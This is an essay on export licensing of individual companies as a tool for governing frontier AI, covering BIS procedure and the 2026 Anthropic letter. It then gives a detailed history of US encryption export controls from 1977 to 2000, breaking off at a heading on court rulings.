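# Export licensing of individual companies as a way to govern the spread of frontier AI

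## How an export licence works, and what changes when it is aimed at one company

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, or release controlled technology, to a foreign place or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most of its controls are list-based, meaning that BIS publishes a technical description and every exporter whose product meets it must follow the same rule.

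A government that wants to slow or steer the spread of an AI capability can also license firms one at a time, because only a few supply the most advanced chips and models. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it wrote privately to the AI developer Anthropic and required a licence for two of its models. A letter to one company bypasses much of the ordinary licensing procedure, and how well company-specific licensing can govern the spread of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) depends in part on that procedure.

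### From product to licence

BIS's *Part 736*, the chapter on general prohibitions, says that an exporter needs no licence unless the regulations expressly require one. To find out whether they do, a firm follows the steps in BIS's *Part 732*, beginning with whether its product is "subject to the EAR". That category includes American items anywhere in the world, foreign products with more than a minimum share of controlled American content, and some foreign products made with American technology. It excludes items that another agency controls exclusively. It also excludes publicly available technology and software, with a few exceptions such as certain encryption programs. The exclusion for publicly available software and technology is relevant to open-weight AI models, whose files anyone can download.

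Next the firm classifies the product against the Commerce Control List, where each entry has its own number. The firm may classify the product itself, but it remains liable if it gets the answer wrong. It may instead ask BIS, which has 14 days to reply. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list goes into a residual class called EAR99.

The third factor in whether an item needs a licence is its destination. Each entry on the control list gives reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a chart shows which reasons trigger a licence requirement for exports to each country. The same machine can therefore be exported to one country without a licence but need one for another.

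An item that would otherwise need no licence may need one because of who will use it or for what. Even an EAR99 item needs a licence if the exporter knows that it will be used for a prohibited purpose, such as a nuclear weapons programme. Licence requirements also apply to buyers on the Entity List, which names parties whose activities BIS considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. BIS generally presumes that it will deny applications to supply them (*News and Updates*, September 2025). In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it then suspended that change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

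Some exports that would otherwise need a licence are allowed under a licence exception, a standing permission with published terms. An exporter that uses an exception certifies that it meets the terms, and does not have to apply. Exceptions mostly lift controls based on the list and the country chart. They seldom allow exports to a prohibited end user or for a prohibited end use.

When a firm has to apply for a licence, BIS's *Part 750* gives the bureau nine days to decide the application, return it or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial and must cite legal grounds for a denial, and one that does not reply in time loses its say in the decision. A disagreement goes to an interagency Operating Committee, then to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce,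 and a department that still dissents can appeal to the President. The whole process must finish within 90 days, not counting time officials spend checking the buyer, seeking assurances from a foreign government or negotiating terms with the applicant. An approval can carry conditions, and BIS can revoke a licence without notice. A firm facing denial receives written reasons, so far as national security allows, and has 20 days to answer them.

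The penalties are heavy enough to make most large firms careful. BIS's *Penalties* page lists maximum criminal penalties of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. Civil fines can reach $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting altogether, and in urgent cases it can do so for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company.

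An export need not cross a border. The legal definition in BIS's *Export* includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. It excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. BIS's *Deemed exports* notes that permanent residents and naturalised citizens do not count as foreign for this purpose. A control on technology can therefore restrict what a laboratory shares with its own foreign researchers.

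The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls separately licenses military goods on the US Munitions List, under stricter rules than Commerce's. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, gives the example of deemed exports. Commerce treats a deemed export as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, while State counts every country where the recipient holds or has ever held citizenship, or now holds permanent residency. The government sometimes moves products between the two departments' lists, as it did in November 2026 when it moved firearm sound suppressors from State to Commerce.

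### A published rule and a private letter

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it. The legal basis for the June 2026 letter is BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. This rule allows the bureau to notify a person individually that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence bodies in China, Russia and certain other countries. Firms call such a notice an is-informed letter. BIS (2008) described similar clauses for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons.

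The clause covers any item subject to the EAR, including items that BIS has never listed, and it depends on the bureau's own judgment of risk, not on what the exporter knows or suspects. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, and the only licence exception left is for certain government uses. BIS also sends milder notices. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes "red flag" and "supplier list" letters, which warn a firm about particular foreign customers.

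Anyone can read a list-based control. In January 2026, for example, BIS offered case-by-case review for sales to China of chips below two published limits, one on processing performance and one on memory bandwidth, and any chip designer could check a product against those numbers. An is-informed letter, by contrast, goes only to its recipient. The government does not make such letters public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so competitors and customers learn of one only if someone discloses it.

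The letter binds at once. Under the weapons clauses, BIS requires an exporter to halt even goods already in transit. A published rule can also take effect quickly. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) section exempts export controls from most of the general federal law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, so BIS need not collect comments before it acts. It filed a major rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, put it into force three days later and invited comments afterwards. Rules take long mainly because officials have to draft them and settle their differences, and a letter avoids most of that work. For example, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme for chips and model weights, but took another 18 months to rescind it formally.

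Is-informed letters also do not require formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce can therefore impose the licence requirement alone, but a company that then applies for a licence faces full review by several departments, unless Commerce withdraws or amends the letter. Congress also has less warning, because the statute requires the President to notify two committees before amending the regulations, and a letter does not amend them.

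A recipient has few ways to challenge the requirement. BIS's *Part 756* allows an appeal within 45 days, but the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, whose decision is final. The requirement stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. The ordinary law of judicial review does not apply, so a lawsuit has to rest on narrower grounds, such as a claim that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers. The government may show classified evidence to the judge alone.

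The best argument for the letter is speed, particularly when a capability is new and nobody has worked out how to define it. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) described the letters as a way to get ahead of the bureau's own rulemaking on emerging technologies, and BIS had written to chip companies in 2022 shortly before it published broad chip controls. Secrecy also has some value, because foreign buyers can use a public threshold to choose a product just beneath it, and people can learn of a dangerous flaw from a public notice about it. If only two or three firms make an item, a few letters cover nearly everyone that a general rule would. BIS can also tailor a letter to one product or one class of customer, then change the terms with another letter.

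The first objection is that a company cannot design a product to meet a standard it has never seen, and its competitors cannot tell whether they will be next. The lawyer in Export Compliance Daily complained that the items in such letters were not on the control list and that BIS was not treating companies equally. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, made much the same complaint in July 2026 about making policy by private letter.

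Bargaining is another danger. If no text states what would satisfy the government, the company has to ask, and officials can ask for things that have little to do with the risk. The pressure also reaches companies that have received no letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path for releasing models set out in a June 2026 executive order.

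Most of the case for the letter applies only to its first weeks, because once officials understand a risk well enough to describe it, they can publish the description. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to an intermediate option, a temporary class on the Commerce Control List, known as 0Y521, which holds items while the government decides on a permanent classification. Every developer would then see the same technical threshold. The government would give up secrecy and some freedom to adjust terms for each firm, but that freedom also makes unequal treatment easy.

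### Chips, weights and access

A government can try to control an AI capability by licensing the chips that run a model, the file that holds its weights, or the use of the model once it is running. Export regulators have the most experience with chips, which are physical objects that BIS can describe in numbers and somebody has to ship. The usual weakness is diversion, in which a buyer transfers a lawfully exported item to a person, or puts it to a use, that the licence does not allow.

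Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, and a stolen copy can be copied any number of times. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on weights. According to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, the control applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The November 2026 rule removed this control from the list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

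Access is the hardest to fit into export law, because the hardware and the weights stay where they are while a user sends requests over a network and receives answers. BIS has long held that such remote use is not an export if the user cannot download the software and receives no code or controlled technology. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing. The November 2026 rule narrows it. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to more than 570 chips at the performance limit in the January 2026 rule. The licence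 still covers the export of the chips, and the remote customer's identity only determines whether the exporter needs one.

In the June 2026 letter, Commerce instead treated access to a model as itself a release of controlled technology. Mayer Brown calls this novel and sees a difficulty with the EAR's definition of "technology", which is information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify that item. The firm also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then pending in Congress that would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS plainly had that authority already.

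Whether the licence covers chips, model weights or access also determines who has to enforce it. Chip makers have to vet buyers, and a developer whose weights need a licence has to keep them secure. If access needs a licence, the company running the service has to identify its users, possibly millions of people, and determine which ones count as foreign.

### Four questions for any licensing regime

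The government enforces a licence successfully if the people it means to exclude do not obtain the item in amounts that matter, officials have a fair chance of discovering diversion, and permitted users keep their access. The last condition is needed because a company can comply with almost any restriction by cutting off everybody, which in practice bans even the users the licence allows.

It is harder to tell who influenced a licensing decision when the documents are private. The risk is capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour a firm it regulates or that firm's rivals. Officials cannot avoid some contact with companies, because companies usually understand their products better than officials do. A reasonable standard is that officials act on evidence they could defend to an informed outsider, treat comparable products alike and do not trade approval for unrelated concessions.

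Export licensing restrains only suppliers within the government's reach. If foreign rivals sell a comparable item, a condition known as foreign availability, refusing a licence may lose the domestic company a sale while barely affecting the buyer. The control succeeds if buyers have to wait, or settle for something clearly worse, for long enough to be useful, and if the sales that go to rivals do not fund a foreign substitute that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

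The regime should also be judged on whether it lasted as long as the danger behind it, and whether it ended, or became a published rule, because officials had reason to think the danger had changed. So a requirement that holds for three weeks while a developer repairs a fault may have done its job. A control that officials drop because of lobbying fails the test, even if it was in force for ten years.

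## Encryption, 1977 to 1996: product-by-product licences and weakened keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For decades the United States licensed encryption exports product by product, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on what could leave the country. Officials often settled the terms with one software company at a time, as they later did with makers of chips and AI models.

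### The quarrel with the universities

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, so the State Department controlled the whole technology as a munition, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). Both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and Whitfield Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography, so they had a side in the dispute they describe.

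The encryption market changed in the 1970s. The US government adopted a cipher based on IBM's work as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and university researchers published public-key methods, which let two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

In 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that Stanford researchers might break export law by presenting their public-key work at a conference. The law covered technical information as well as equipment, and foreigners could attend the conference. The employee was acting unofficially, and the researchers went ahead after consulting the university's lawyers, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The NSA also imposed a short-lived secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University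 of Wisconsin.

The NSA then turned to the American Council on Education, an association of universities, hoping it would recommend legal limits on research and publication. The association's study group proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. This review began in 1980 as a two-year experiment and was still running in 1996. By then the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council saw no lasting damage to research. The review probably did little to slow the field, since authors could ignore the NSA's comments and the central ideas were already in print. Even so, it is a close precedent for the pause in cryptography research that, according to The New York Times, the NSA requested from OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026.

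### How the NSA reviewed a product

The government had more power over products than over papers, because a company needed permission to sell abroad. Until 1983 every export of encryption needed its own licence from the State Department. Officials then relaxed the rules in stages for some products, such as those that only check a user's identity and those that banks use only to move money.

For most other products, a company could either apply for a munitions licence or ask the State Department to rule that the product belonged on the Commerce Department's list. A munitions licence named the product and the customer, which was awkward for software that passed through several resellers. A product on the Commerce list usually needed only one government review. The State Department had no deadline for munitions licences and did not have to consider whether similar products were available abroad.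 It could refuse a licence on general grounds of national interest, and no court could review its decisions.

The NSA judged how each product would affect national security, and companies usually discussed a design with the agency before they applied. Officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies told the council that they had spent much longer negotiating changes beforehand, and that they never applied for licences for products that officials had already said would be rejected. Both accounts can be true, so the approval rate is a poor measure of how much the agency blocked.

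The NSA would not promise a licence for a product that did not yet exist, and the reasons for a refusal could be classified. One company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials assured it that approval would be a formality, but it was still waiting more than a year later. The State Department could also refuse an export that the NSA had accepted. It delayed the export of encryption for an American bank's branch in China because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

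The control even covered software that contained no encryption but had an interface through which users could add it. Microsoft got approval for such an interface in Windows NT and shipped the product worldwide with a weak encryption module. Another large American vendor, also with a modular product, could not find a workable way to qualify. Because the reviews were private, outsiders could not tell whether the two products differed in a relevant way.

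Several companies would talk to the Council only in confidence because they feared that public criticism would hurt their next licence applications. The lack of open protest was therefore poor evidence that the industry was content.

### Forty bits

The length of a key, measured in bits, limits how hard a cipher can be to break. A key of *n* bits can take 2^*n* values, so each extra bit doubles the number. If the cipher has no other flaw, an attacker has to try keys until one works, on average half of them. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion.

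In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau describe a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a company that made encryption software. The National Research Council, using a chronology from the NSA, says the government's agreement was with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body. A product qualified only if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher and users could not alter the encryption. The company applying also had to encrypt test data from the State Department and return the correct result.

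This was closer to a general rule than to a licence for one firm, since any company could meet the conditions. But the detailed conditions appeared in a State Department newsletter rather than in the Federal Register, and the department could change them without public comment. RSA Data Security also owned both ciphers, so every company that wanted quick approval had to license them from it.

The Council found no technical analysis behind the figure of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Keys that short were too weak for businesses with secrets that needed to stay safe for years. The NSA could break a single 40-bit message, but it also had to scan huge volumes of traffic and decide in a fraction of a second what to record. Even weak encryption would obstruct that scanning if many people used it.

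In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney published a recording of an encrypted session between a Netscape web browser and Netscape's online shop, and challenged others to decrypt it. The session was encrypted with a 40-bit key and contained a fictitious customer's order. In August Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, announced in *SSL challenge -- broken* (1995) that he had decrypted it. He had used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three institutions. They found the key in eight days after searching slightly more than half of the possibilities, at about 800,000 keys a second.

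Another group had found the same key two hours earlier. Later that month volunteers across the internet broke a second challenge in under 32 hours. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) repeated Doligez's result in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. The computer's manufacturer put the cost of breaking a message at $584, while Netscape had estimated at least $10,000.

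These results also cast doubt on Diffie and Landau's estimate that a 1992 personal computer could break a 40-bit message in about a month. Doligez's search took roughly 960 machine-days on faster equipment three years later. In 1992 the 40-bit limit probably gave more protection against amateurs than their estimate suggests, but that protection was disappearing quickly.

American companies wanted to export DES, whose 56-bit key has 65,536 (2^16) times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Doligez's machines would have needed about 524,000 days, or more than 1,400 years, to break one. Computing power per dollar was doubling roughly every 18 months, so an attacker with a fixed budget would have had to wait about 24 years to close the gap. An intelligence agency could shorten that by spending more and building special hardware. The dispute over 16 bits was therefore largely about whether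 foreign customers could have encryption that would stop criminals and competitors but perhaps not a government.

### The Lotus Notes bargain

Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, sold Notes, a program that companies used to share documents and messages. Its American customers had 64-bit keys, while foreign customers had to accept 40-bit keys and were losing confidence in the product. In January 1996 Lotus announced that the US government had agreed to let it export 64-bit keys.

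Lotus's technical note *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* explains how this worked. Whenever the international edition created a 64-bit key to keep data confidential, it encrypted 24 of the bits with a public key that the government had supplied and attached the result to the message. Only the NSA, which held the matching private key, could recover those 24 bits. It would still have to search 2^40 possibilities for the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else faced 2^64, about 16.8 million times as many.

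Lotus could describe its exported product as 64-bit, and foreign customers gained real protection against everyone except the American government. The NSA kept roughly the access it had under the 40-bit limit. In return, Lotus built a means of access for the NSA into every copy it exported, and accepted what EE Times' *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996) described as the agency's right to spy on foreign targets. The arrangement also meant that anyone who stole the NSA's private key could reduce all international Notes traffic to 40-bit strength.

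Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, told the Wall Street Journal, "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution," but said the bargain was not the right answer in the long term. His remarks are reproduced in the IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). Lotus had concluded that a general change in the law was unlikely, so it negotiated for itself. Its agreement did not help competitors with the same problem, who would have had to approach the NSA themselves.

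### Enforcement against people and firms

Export control depends on officials being able to identify who exported a product. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and gave it away. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, where people abroad could copy it. In 1993 Zimmermann learned that he was under criminal investigation for possible export violations. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charges or an explanation.

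Diffie and Landau suspect that a book influenced the decision not to prosecute Zimmermann. MIT Press had published the program's source code on paper, in an easily scanned typeface, and the government did not try to stop it. A prosecution would have raised the question of why the same text was legal in print but criminal on a disk. A simpler problem for prosecutors was that Zimmermann had not posted the program himself and had warned people not to use it abroad.

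The State Department had already treated printed code and code on disk differently in another case. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* included printed source code, and American buyers also received a disk with the same code. When the engineer Philip Karn asked for a ruling, the department allowed him to export the book but not the disk. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the printed code. The National Research Council found some logic in the decision, because typing in the code takes effort and introduces mistakes, and because approving the disk would have made it hard to refuse similar software. It reasoned similarly that a few foreign copies of PGP were harmless but 20 million might not be. It still concluded that the controls, taken this far, looked "manifestly ridiculous". Karn and others took the dispute over source code to court.

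Companies could also move the work abroad. An American firm could sell a product without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which would add the encryption and resell it, or it could cooperate with a legally independent partner overseas. Using a foreign subsidiary was riskier if Americans worked there. One large bank told the Council that a single American citizen working on encryption software in England could bring that software under American export controls. In early 1996, RSA Data Security announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software, which might have been stronger than anything the company could easily export from the United States.

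Officials had trouble defining what counted as an export on the internet. In 1994 the State Department suggested in a letter to a lawyer that an American site could offer encryption software if it blocked users outside the United States and Canada. Alternatively, the site could keep the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, and post the current name beside a notice restricting the software to American and Canadian users. Such advice did not bind the department, even towards the person who had asked for it.

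The controls worked much better against large software companies. They sold finished products under their own names and had reputations to protect, and few would risk prosecution. Trusted Information Systems, a security firm, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software, such as a word processor, with encryption built in. Most people do not seek out a separate encryption program, so control over the leading American products affected what ordinary foreign businesses used.

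Some foreign products were also poor. The Council found from the products' manuals that one British program accepted keys of a single character, although it doubted that comparable American products were better on average.

The controls kept strong encryption out of most packaged software, but largely failed to keep it from people who particularly wanted it, including the most important targets. Major powers wrote their own ciphers, and a determined group could download PGP. The controls also obstructed many users whom the policy was meant to allow. Foreign branches of American firms were supposed to receive licences for strong encryption almost automatically, but potential users told the Council that the branches often did not.

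### What the controls cost and what they bought

Congress had asked the National Research Council to study encryption policy. The Council appointed a committee of 16 experts, including many former officials. Thirteen of the 16 members held security clearances. The committee's report appeared in mid-1996.

The committee could not calculate the cost to industry precisely. The controls affected a market worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, and possibly more than 100 times that if it included every product that could contain encryption. Trade groups gave figures as far apart as $160 million in known losses for 1993 and $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue at risk. Nobody could count lost sales reliably, because few buyers explain why they chose a competitor and some never invite an American company to bid.

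The evidence that the controls harmed American users was stronger. No law limited encryption inside the United States, but companies saved money by selling one exportable version everywhere. Netscape offered a 128-bit browser in American shops and a 40-bit version for download, and most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. The FBI acknowledged in evidence to the committee that the controls might have slowed the spread of encryption at home. Diffie and Landau argue that by the 1990s officials valued the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for their effect abroad.

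The Clinton administration said it did not want to restrict encryption within the country. Its *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy* held that export controls were necessary for national security, though officials could streamline the procedures. Senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run but wanted to delay the change. Much of their general intelligence came from sifting large volumes of unencrypted messages, so each year that foreign companies went without strong encryption was valuable to them. The NSA also learned from the licensing process how American products worked, often down to the source code. If customers switched to foreign suppliers, the agency would lose that information.

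The amount of intelligence gained from the delay is secret. The National Research Council accepted that the controls had significantly slowed the worldwide use of encryption, but it could not separate their effect from lack of interest, since few Americans used encryption either. The members of its committee who had clearances concluded that the secret details were not essential to the choice of policy, and the whole committee found that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. That finding carries weight because most committee members could see classified evidence.

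The committee recommended relaxing the controls but keeping some of them. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily, and the government should raise the limit as computers improved. In exchange, companies would give the government full technical details of their products in confidence. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that broke a DES message in less than three days.

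For encryption stronger than DES, the committee proposed a form of company-specific licensing based on a list of approved buyers. These companies could obtain the products quickly if they kept them from others and promised to hand over readable text when lawfully asked. The government would give the list or its criteria to anyone who asked, so sellers would know in advance which customers qualified.

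### The offer of 1996

The administration did not accept the central recommendation. In 1993 it had tried to reconcile strong encryption with government access through the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys and left copies of them with federal agencies, but few people wanted to buy it. In autumn 1996 the administration tied government access to exports instead. During 1997 and 1998 a company could export 56-bit products if it committed to developing key recovery, which lets someone other than the user retrieve the key so that police with legal authority can read the messages.

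Each company had to file a plan for building and selling such products. Permission lasted six months at a time, and officials would renew it only if the company had made the promised progress. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the new policy into the regulations on 30 December. The bureau, which later became BIS, took over most encryption licensing from the State Department. Many of the staff moved with it, and the Justice Department gained a role in the process.

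The government conceded more at first than it had to Lotus. Notes had given it access from the first copy sold, whereas the new licences let companies export ordinary 56-bit products without special access in return for work on later products that would provide it. The six-monthly review was meant to hold companies to that promise. It also gave officials a say in what each company designed next, and made its current exports depend on whether they were satisfied with its plans.

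According to Diffie and Landau, the bargain suited the police better than the NSA. A system built around individual court orders helps an investigator with a named suspect, but not an agency that wants to scan foreign traffic unnoticed. As the government's proposals moved towards police needs, the intelligence agencies supported them less forcefully.

The companies could build the products they had promised, but they could not make customers buy them. Foreign businesses had little reason to choose a product whose keys the American authorities might obtain, and many users had come to expect 128-bit keys. In September 1998, before the two years were up, the administration allowed 56-bit exports without requiring the promise.

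## Encryption, 1996 to 2015: why most controls were lifted and what remained

Between the end of 1996 and January 2000, the US government lifted most of its export controls on commercial encryption. It stopped tying a company's exports to promises about future products, exempted one group of customers after another, and finally let companies export almost any product to almost any private buyer. Foreign competition, faster code-breaking, lawsuits and lobbying all contributed to this change. The order of events helps show how much each factor mattered.

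### From company promises to classes of customer

The Commerce Department took over most encryption licensing on 30 December 1996. Companies could now export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop key recovery, but the transfer relaxed few other controls. The Bureau of Export Administration withheld several exemptions that applied to other dual-use goods, so encryption software stayed under control even if it was publicly available, as did foreign products with very little American content. The law required officials to consider whether foreign firms already sold comparable goods, but President Clinton set that requirement aside for encryption. He determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing secrets.

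Some exporters found Commerce harder to deal with than the State Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), a rule of 22 September, summarised their complaints. Licences took longer because more departments now reviewed each application. A company with permission to ship to 30 countries had to file a new application to add one more, whereas State had accepted a letter. The bureau estimated that a company needed 40 hours to write a key-recovery plan and eight hours for each progress report.

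The September rule let banks and other financial institutions in listed countries buy general-purpose encryption products with keys of any length, after one technical review of the product. The seller did not need a key-recovery plan. A bank could use the product for its own business and to deal with customers, but the customers could not use it to communicate with each other. Banks were probably an easy place to start, because governments already regulated them and could demand their records.

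The administration had announced a wider change six days earlier. The Bureau of Export Administration put it into force on 31 December through a second rule, also titled *Encryption Items* (1998). Companies could export 56-bit products without a key-recovery plan to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. American firms could send products of any key length to their own subsidiaries outside those seven countries. Insurers, health organisations and online merchants in the listed countries became eligible recipients, as banks already were. The rule also created License Exception ENC, the standing permission that still covers most encryption exports.

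Sorting exports by customer produced fine distinctions. An online merchant could use strong encryption to take an order or sell an airline ticket, but not for general messaging or a joint engineering project. Hospitals qualified, while foreign drug manufacturers and military clinics did not. Still, a company could tell from the categories whether its exports qualified, and its current exports no longer depended on whether officials approved of its plans.

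By the 1999 fiscal year, officials were refusing very few encryption licences. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) counted 1,749 applications that year, of which officials approved 1,517, worth about $3.7 billion, denied 20 and returned 212 without a decision. As in earlier years, the figures leave out sales for which companies did not apply for a licence.

### The Wassenaar change and the January 2000 rule

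The United States had also spent two years trying to get other countries to adopt similar controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (33 at the time) that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. On 3 December 1998 the members agreed to stop controlling encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits, and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits.

The agreement also narrowed an exemption that had let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. Members now agreed to control such software if its keys were longer than 64 bits. Countries with strict rules could therefore relax them, while those that had relied on the exemption were supposed to tighten theirs.

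Reactions to the 1998 Wassenaar agreement varied. David Aaron, the President's envoy on encryption, said it went a long way towards fairer competition for exporters (USIS, *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision*, 1998). The German economics ministry called it a relaxation and pointed out that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for key-recovery products. Kuner, who translated the ministry's statement in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), said the remark was aimed at the United States. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees technical standards for the internet, deplored the agreement as a further limit on encryption software (*1998 Statements on Cryptography*, 1998).

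According to the German account, the United States persuaded its allies to accept a 64-bit limit on mass-market software, but not the key-recovery policy it had been pressing on its own companies. The limit would lapse after two years unless all the members renewed it.

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would free most of the remaining exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into force on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, a company could sell products of any key length to any non-government customer outside the seven prohibited countries and a few other embargoed areas. Retail products could go to governments as well. A company could usually begin exporting 30 days after it filed a complete request for review unless the bureau told it otherwise, whereas under the old system it had to wait for a reply.

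The rule was even more lenient with published source code, the human-readable form of a program. If nobody had to pay a licence fee to use the code commercially, its author could post it on the internet without any review, provided they emailed the address to the bureau. Posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a prohibited country. This removed most of the legal danger for people in Phil Zimmermann's position, whom prosecutors had investigated after his program spread abroad.

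### Foreign products and faster machines

Companies had long argued that the controls only shifted sales to foreign competitors. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) found 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than 56-bit DES. The study rated foreign and American products as comparable in quality on average.

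Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid part of the survey's cost, and two of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. These ties are little reason to doubt the count, because the survey listed the products and their makers. But the researchers found most of the products through web searches and appeals to mailing lists, and they did not measure how many people used each one, so the count gave obscure and widely used programs equal weight.

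The German company Brokat is better evidence of lost business. A presidential advisory group, whose 1998 report Hoffman and colleagues reproduced, said Brokat had entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. It then won half of the European market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had cost American firms sales of banking software as well as encryption. The group also reported that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that every American product contained a back door for the US government. The Lotus bargain of 1996 must have made this claim easier to believe.

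Even so, foreign availability does not explain the timing very well. Hundreds of foreign products existed in 1996, when the President decided that they need not affect policy. In early 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration still reported that few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and that the controls could be "very effective", while it was removing most of those controls.

Foreign competition better explains one later step. In its January 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration had promised to protect American exporters if the European Union let encryption move freely among its members and certain other countries. The EU adopted such a system in June. In October, a further bureau rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, dropped the 30-day wait and the restrictions on government customers for the EU and eight other countries. The eight were the countries the EU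 had chosen, except for the United States itself and Canada, which American rules already exempted.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), by Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar, repeated the survey and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. The earlier survey had counted 805 foreign products, but the drop probably reflects different search methods more than a shrinking industry. The later survey shows that buyers still had plenty of foreign alternatives, but it cannot show why officials changed policy 16 years earlier.

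Advances in code-breaking could explain the timing of one part of the retreat. In July 1998 a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had built for less than $250,000 found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. An average search would have taken between four and five days. Two months later the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery.

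The machine made 56-bit encryption less valuable to customers and less worrying to intelligence officials, who presumably had better machines of their own. This helps explain why the administration gave up the 56-bit limit so soon, but not why officials later freed 128-bit products. The same machine would have taken more than three years on average to break a 64-bit key, and a 128-bit key was far beyond its reach. If code-breaking had been the main influence on policy, officials would have had reason to raise the limit gradually and keep it just within what they could break.

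### What the courts held

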